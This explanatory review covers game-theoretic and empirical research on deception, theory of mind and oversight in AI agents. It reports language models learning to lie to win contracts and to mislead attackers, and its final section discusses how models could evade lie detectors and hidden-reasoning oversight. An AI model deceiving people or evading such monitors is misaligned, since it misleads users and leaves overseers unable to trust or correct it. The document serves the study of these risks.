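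An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP) models an agent that plans while uncertain about others. The agent has a list of possible opponents and a probability for each, which it updates after every move. A level 1 agent's list contains level 0 opponents, each with its own model of a level −1 agent. The list cannot include a level 2 opponent, because that opponent contains a full model of the level 1 agent. To represent it, the level 1 agent would need a copy of itself inside its model of the opponent, and that copy would need to contain another copy, without end.

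The agent cannot tell from updating that the true opponent is missing from the list, because the probabilities on the list always add up to 1. If every explanation fits badly, the agent favours the least bad one, which is why the level 0 receiver becomes confident that a deceiver is random.

The ℵ (aleph) mechanism adds two tests, which the agent applies to each opponent on its list:

- **Typical behaviour:** In the ultimatum game, the agent simulates 200 sequences of moves for each opponent and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. It then compares how well the real sequence compresses. A sender who keeps repeating the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random.
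- **Expected reward:** The agent simulates how much it should have earned against each opponent and compares this with its actual earnings. Random offers average 0.5, so a receiver who accepts them all should have about 3 units after six rounds. If the offers were all 0.1, it would have 0.6.

The agent permanently removes any opponent that fails either test from the list. Once the list is empty, the agent falls back on a fixed policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is the grim trigger described earlier, so the agent refuses all further offers. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it chooses the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

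The threat works because the deceiver reasons more deeply than its victim. It can simulate the victim, so it can foresee what will set off the alarm and what will happen next.

### What the alarm achieves

Without the alarm, level 1 senders in the ultimatum game keep 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects. One setting of the alarm cuts the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The senders still pretend to be random, but they have to vary their offers and include some generous ones.

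A smaller gap does not always benefit the receiver. Without the alarm, the deceived receiver earns about 0.1 per round. With it, the best settings double the receiver's earnings if the sender is willing to keep as little as 0.1. But if the sender insists on keeping at least half, almost every setting leaves the receiver with less than 0.1, because the alarm soon ends all cooperation. The sender also loses, which makes the threat credible.

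False alarms are the main weakness. The setting that produced the 40% reduction accepts only the middle 40% of simulated earnings, so a single check should wrongly reject a truly random sender roughly 60% of the time. Even with the most lenient settings, the receiver's average earnings from a random sender fall from 0.5 to about 0.4. With the strictest, a false alarm during the game is almost certain.

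Alon and colleagues also tested a 12-round zero-sum game. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown. Only the row player may know which of the two games they are playing, and neither sees the payments until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
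| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An honest row player in game 1 prefers the top row, which leads a level 0 column player to choose the middle column and lose nothing. A level 1 row player starts with the bottom row to suggest that they are playing game 2. The column player then chooses left and loses 4 points. On average, the deceiver finishes 7 points ahead.

A level 2 column player is a better deceiver than the level 1 row player. It recognises the row player's bluff and chooses right, so the row player loses 2 each time it plays the bottom row. If the row player has the alarm, it notices that the column player is behaving oddly and switches to honest play in the top row, where it cannot lose. The column player then moves to the middle column, and both get 0.

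These results narrow the claim that a defender must reason one level deeper than a deceiver. An agent one level below its opponent can limit its losses without understanding the deception. It still doesn't come out ahead or learn what the deceiver is hiding, so the claim may hold for investigators who want to dominate deceivers. Alon and colleagues present the alarm as an alternative to deeper reasoning, which they say could become a resource-intensive arms race. They tested the alarm only at the lowest levels of reasoning but expect it to work at higher ones too.

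Some deceivers can get around the threat of losing cooperation. One that imitates an honest agent closely enough will pass both tests. If everyone behaves erratically, deception also becomes harder to distinguish from noise. A deceiver could behave well until the end, when little cooperation is left to withdraw. One that cares only about finishing ahead of its victim may not mind losing cooperation.

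The alarm can also lead an agent to punish the wrong opponents. Any behaviour that the agent cannot explain triggers the alarm, including honest mistakes, unexpected generosity and the moves of opponents simpler than those on the agent's list. A level 2 receiver with the alarm might therefore stop dealing with a simple sender that it could have persuaded to offer more.

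## What the model can say about deceptive AI

The agents in the 2023 simulation could stand for people or machines. In a follow-up, Song, Sarkadi and colleagues modelled AI agents as a separate group. They added agents that never change strategy to a population whose other members copy one another, and measured how deception changed. They used Deceiver's Game X, which Sarkadi and Lewis introduced in *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (2024).

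### Deceiver's Game X

The game has three strategies. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are also honest, but check what others tell them. Deceivers try to make others believe something false. In the payoffs below, b is the benefit of fooling a truth-teller, d the cost of deceiving, c the cost of investigating and e an "exposure penalty". Each cell gives the payoff to the agent named on the left.

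| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | b − d | (c − d)(1 − e) |
| Truth-teller | d − b | 0 | c |
| Investigator | (d − c)(1 − e) | −c | 0 |

These payoffs are relative, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. A deceiver never fools an investigator. When the two meet, each incurs its own cost, and the one with the lower cost gets the higher payoff.

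Song and colleagues set b to 0.5 and c to 0.25. If d is 0.4 and there is no exposure penalty, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25, and investigators beat deceivers by 0.15. The result is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers return once deceivers are too rare for checking to be worthwhile.

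The cycle exists only when d is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25, lying reduces a player's payoff less than checking does, so deceivers beat both other strategies. Above 0.5, lying reduces the payoff more than it adds to it, so truth-tellers beat both other strategies. Song and colleagues simulated d at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and found the cycle at 0.4.

Despite its name, the exposure penalty (e) reduces what a deceiver loses when caught, because the formula multiplies that loss by (1 − e). At d = 0.4, a deceiver loses 0.15 to an investigator without the penalty, 0.09 when e is 0.4, and 0.03 when e is 0.8.

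This explains an odd result in the simulations, where raising the penalty moved the population away from truth-telling and towards a mix of deceivers and investigators. The same shift follows from the payoffs. Without the penalty, all three strategies do equally well when the population is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. With e at 0.8, that balance moves to 66%, 8% and 26%. If deceivers instead paid investigators a plain fine of 0.4, it would be 28%, 61% and 11%. Song and colleagues conclude that exposure penalties don't end the cycle, and the fine wouldn't end it either. But their simulations don't rule out that punishing exposed deceivers can help truth-tellers.

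### Adding AI agents that never change strategy

In the main experiment, 900 agents played with their neighbours in one of three networks: a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours; a scale-free network, where a few agents had many connections and most had few; or a fully connected population, where everyone played with everyone. Song and colleagues randomly selected a share of the agents to be AI agents that always told the truth or always investigated. The others could copy these AI agents or each other. The deception cost was 0.4, with no exposure penalty.

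Truth-telling AI agents increased deception among the other agents, while investigating AI agents increased truth-telling. The table shows where each effect peaked. For the scale-free network, it lists the early peak, but a weaker one follows at around 30%.

| Network | Truth-telling AI agents | Resulting deceivers | Investigating AI agents | Resulting truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
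| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Both effects follow from the cycle, in which agents that always play one strategy help whichever strategy beats it. AI agents that always tell the truth help deceivers by giving them a permanent supply of victims. If the AI agents always investigate instead, they keep the number of deceivers low, and truth-tellers benefit from the checking without doing any themselves.

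Song and colleagues also conclude that adding more AI agents can weaken the effect. They describe the resulting shares as percentages of the agents that can change strategy, but the figures for the fully connected network look like percentages of the whole population. Under the model's payoffs, once 30% of agents always tell the truth, investigators can no longer spread, and deceivers should take over the remaining 70%. Once 20% always investigate, truth-tellers should take over the remaining 80%. The reported figures are also 70% and 80%. If these are percentages of the whole population, the decline beyond the peak in that network only means that fewer agents are left to convert. The early peak in the scale-free network needs another explanation, since 1% or 2% of agents hardly changes the number left to convert.

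In the model, investigation is perfectly reliable, and AI agents differ from the others only in that they never change strategy. The experiment supports Sarkadi's dominance cycle, but because the model has no levels of theory of mind, it cannot test whether deception makes agents reason more deeply.

### Whether deception deepens reasoning in language models

Several experiments from 2026 let language models adapt to a competitive setting. They would support the stronger part of Sarkadi's claim only if they showed that deception caused the models to reason at higher levels, not just that the models deceived more.

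Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said and chose a winner. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the private profiles to count false claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

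When their instructions did not mention deception, the six models won 2% to 10% of contracts before this revision and 20% to 48% after it. GPT-5 rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. But the models were already deceptive at the start, telling at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues also tested revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won all nine when the researchers had encouraged deception during the revision, and Qwen3-Max won 67% when they had encouraged honesty. They conclude that deception transfers better and is "an evolutionarily stable strategy". The claim of evolutionary stability goes too far, because a single revision by individual bidders does not test whether a population of deceivers could resist newcomers using other strategies. The client never learns from being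 misled, and nobody measured how deeply the bidders reasoned about the client, so the study shows an increase in deception under competition but not in theory of mind.

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its experiment, an attacker wants private information, such as which team Diana works in, and a defender has to make the attacker leave believing a wrong answer. The attacker may already know part of the answer, for example that Diana is in the Operations division, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker knows. A lie that contradicts what the attacker knows reduces the attacker's trust, and the attacker leaves when trust runs out.

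The team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded it for fooling the attacker, for working out what the attacker already knew, or for both. The first column of results covers only the harder scenarios, where the attacker starts with some knowledge.

| Defender | Fooled the attacker | Identified the attacker's knowledge |
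|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Rewarded for identifying knowledge | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Rewarded for both | 42.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34.4% | 48.9% |

Rewarding deception alone thus improved theory of mind, which is the best evidence from these studies for a causal link of the kind Sarkadi proposes. However, the defender became more accurate at level 1, where it reasons about what the attacker knows, and did not have to reach a higher level.

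A further test did require deeper reasoning, because one attacker bluffed by pretending to know things it didn't. The defender had to consider what the attacker wanted it to believe. Training against this attacker raised the rate at which the defender fooled its opponent from 19.8% to 34.4%, but the defender's accuracy in judging what the attacker knew barely changed, from 22.7% to 25.3%. The attackers followed fixed instructions and did not learn, so there was no arms race.

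Poker provides the clearest example of reasoning that seems to deepen during play. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands per session, and some could keep notes between hands. Their notes typically began with labels such as "aggressive player" and moved on to predictions of what an opponent would do. Many eventually described what the opponent thought of the note-taker. These agents bluffed based on a model of their opponent in 11.6% to 18.2% of hands, while agents without notes never did.

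Memory rather than selection caused the difference here, since every agent was the same model and none copied a more successful rival. Lin and Hou also rated the agents' theory of mind from their notes, which puts agents without notes at a disadvantage. The opponent labels in the notes were right about 55% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

### Measuring depth

Nested language is weak evidence of nested reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four were together when they saw the cake move, a model can answer without keeping their beliefs separate. In an older test called Hi-ToM, only 3 of 120 questions at this depth required tracking four separate events.

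You and your colleagues wrote questions that do require it. Four leading models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% at level 1, 44.6% at level 2 and 20% at level 4. People also did poorly, scoring about 9% at levels 4 and 5, although they could not reread the stories. These models are therefore unreliable even at level 2, which an investigator needs against a level 1 deceiver.

Winning a game is not good evidence of depth of theory of mind either. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models in hide and seek against programs with known levels of theory of mind. On 54 recorded decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the true belief. It was much better at using a correct belief than at working one out. In a larger test, its own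 estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. Training that improved other models' play did not reliably improve their belief estimates.

### Whether theory of mind favours defence

If models get better at theory of mind, it matters whether attackers or defenders gain more. One argument that defenders would gain more is that they only have to recognise hostile intent, whereas a manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it to the target. Recognition might be easier, and could be enough to make an agent stop cooperating or warn others.

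*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* points the other way, because it finds that the investigator needs the extra level. The two claims are compatible if they concern different goals. An agent may notice that something is wrong and walk away without understanding the plan, as agents with the ℵ alarm do. Exposing and defeating the deceiver may still take deeper reasoning.

Deceiver's Game X offers a way to state the disagreement. The argument for defence is that deceiving takes more effort than checking. If it takes only slightly more, investigators beat deceivers but the cycle continues, because truth-tellers replace the investigators once deceivers are rare. Deception disappears only if the effort outweighs the gain. Language models can produce false claims with very little effort, so it isn't obvious that deceiving takes even more effort than checking in their case, let alone more than it gains.

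In older experiments, deceivers mostly had the advantage. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several in which language models lied convincingly but were bad at spotting lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. An automated detector was worse at identifying these players than it was in 28 games between people. Kao and Vats conclude that the models lie better than people, but the result could also mean that honest players in the GPT-4o games reveal less.

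Training can improve detection. Saad and colleagues used Avalon, a game in which two Evil players hide among three Good ones. They had language models write 5,000 utterances for 250 games, along with an investigator's reasoning. The investigator considers what each player believes (level 1) and what strongly suspected players want it to believe (level 2).

After training on this material, the best version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly named both Evil players in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also named both in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. The gain carried over less well to 20 games between people. The same version of Qwen3-8B solved 7, up from 4, but the untrained model solved 8 with a different prompt.

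A small model can therefore learn to match a much stronger one at detecting deception in a familiar setting. The study doesn't show that level 2 reasoning is responsible, because every trained version learned both levels. It also doesn't show whether deceivers or detectors would win an arms race, because the deceivers used scripted tactics and could not adapt to the detector.

### Training and oversight

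Sarkadi's result would matter most for AI safety if it applied to the interaction between a model in training and the people or programs that oversee it. In the simulations, strategies spread because agents copy others who do better. Reinforcement learning can similarly make deception more common when undetected deception earns more reward than honesty, as it did for the defender that learned to mislead attackers.

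Developers decide what to reward and can change it, while the agents in the simulation face the payoffs they are given. A bidder also wants to finish ahead of its rival, but a model in training normally gains nothing from leaving its overseer worse off, so results that depend on agents wanting to beat each other may not carry over.

Overseers also don't evolve the way investigators do. In Deceiver's Game X, investigators die out when deceivers are rare because checking no longer benefits them. A developer can keep running checks that find nothing, like the AI agents that always investigate. But an overseer that never improves gives the AI it oversees a fixed target. The GPT-4o client was such a target, and bidders won far more contracts after revising their instructions once.

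The analogy is weakest on the need to reason one level deeper than the deceiver. An investigator who sees only behaviour has to infer what the deceiver thinks, but someone overseeing an AI system may be able to inspect its reasoning directly. In the poker experiment, one agent noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", and later won a hand by raising three times with weak cards. Anyone who read the note could understand the bluff without reasoning more deeply than the bluffer.

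Software can also help with more deeply nested beliefs. You and colleagues had models record who saw each event and who knew about it, then had a simple program work out the beliefs from that record. GPT-6 Sol scored 76% on level 4 questions with this method, up from 42% with step-by-step reasoning. The method relies on an accurate record of who knows what, which a deceiver would have reason to distort.

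Overseers may lose access to models' reasoning, because models might come to solve hard problems without writing it down. Overseers would then depend more on models' internal activity. *Rift* (2026) describes a signal in this activity that perfectly separated lies from truthful answers in two models, including lies the models made up themselves. The signal still worked when the models were told to make the lie sound natural.

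In those tests, the models lied because they were prompted to, and they had not been trained to avoid the detector. A developer who rewarded models for a low signal might end up with models that lie without producing it. Such a signal is therefore more trustworthy if developers use it to check models and not to train them.
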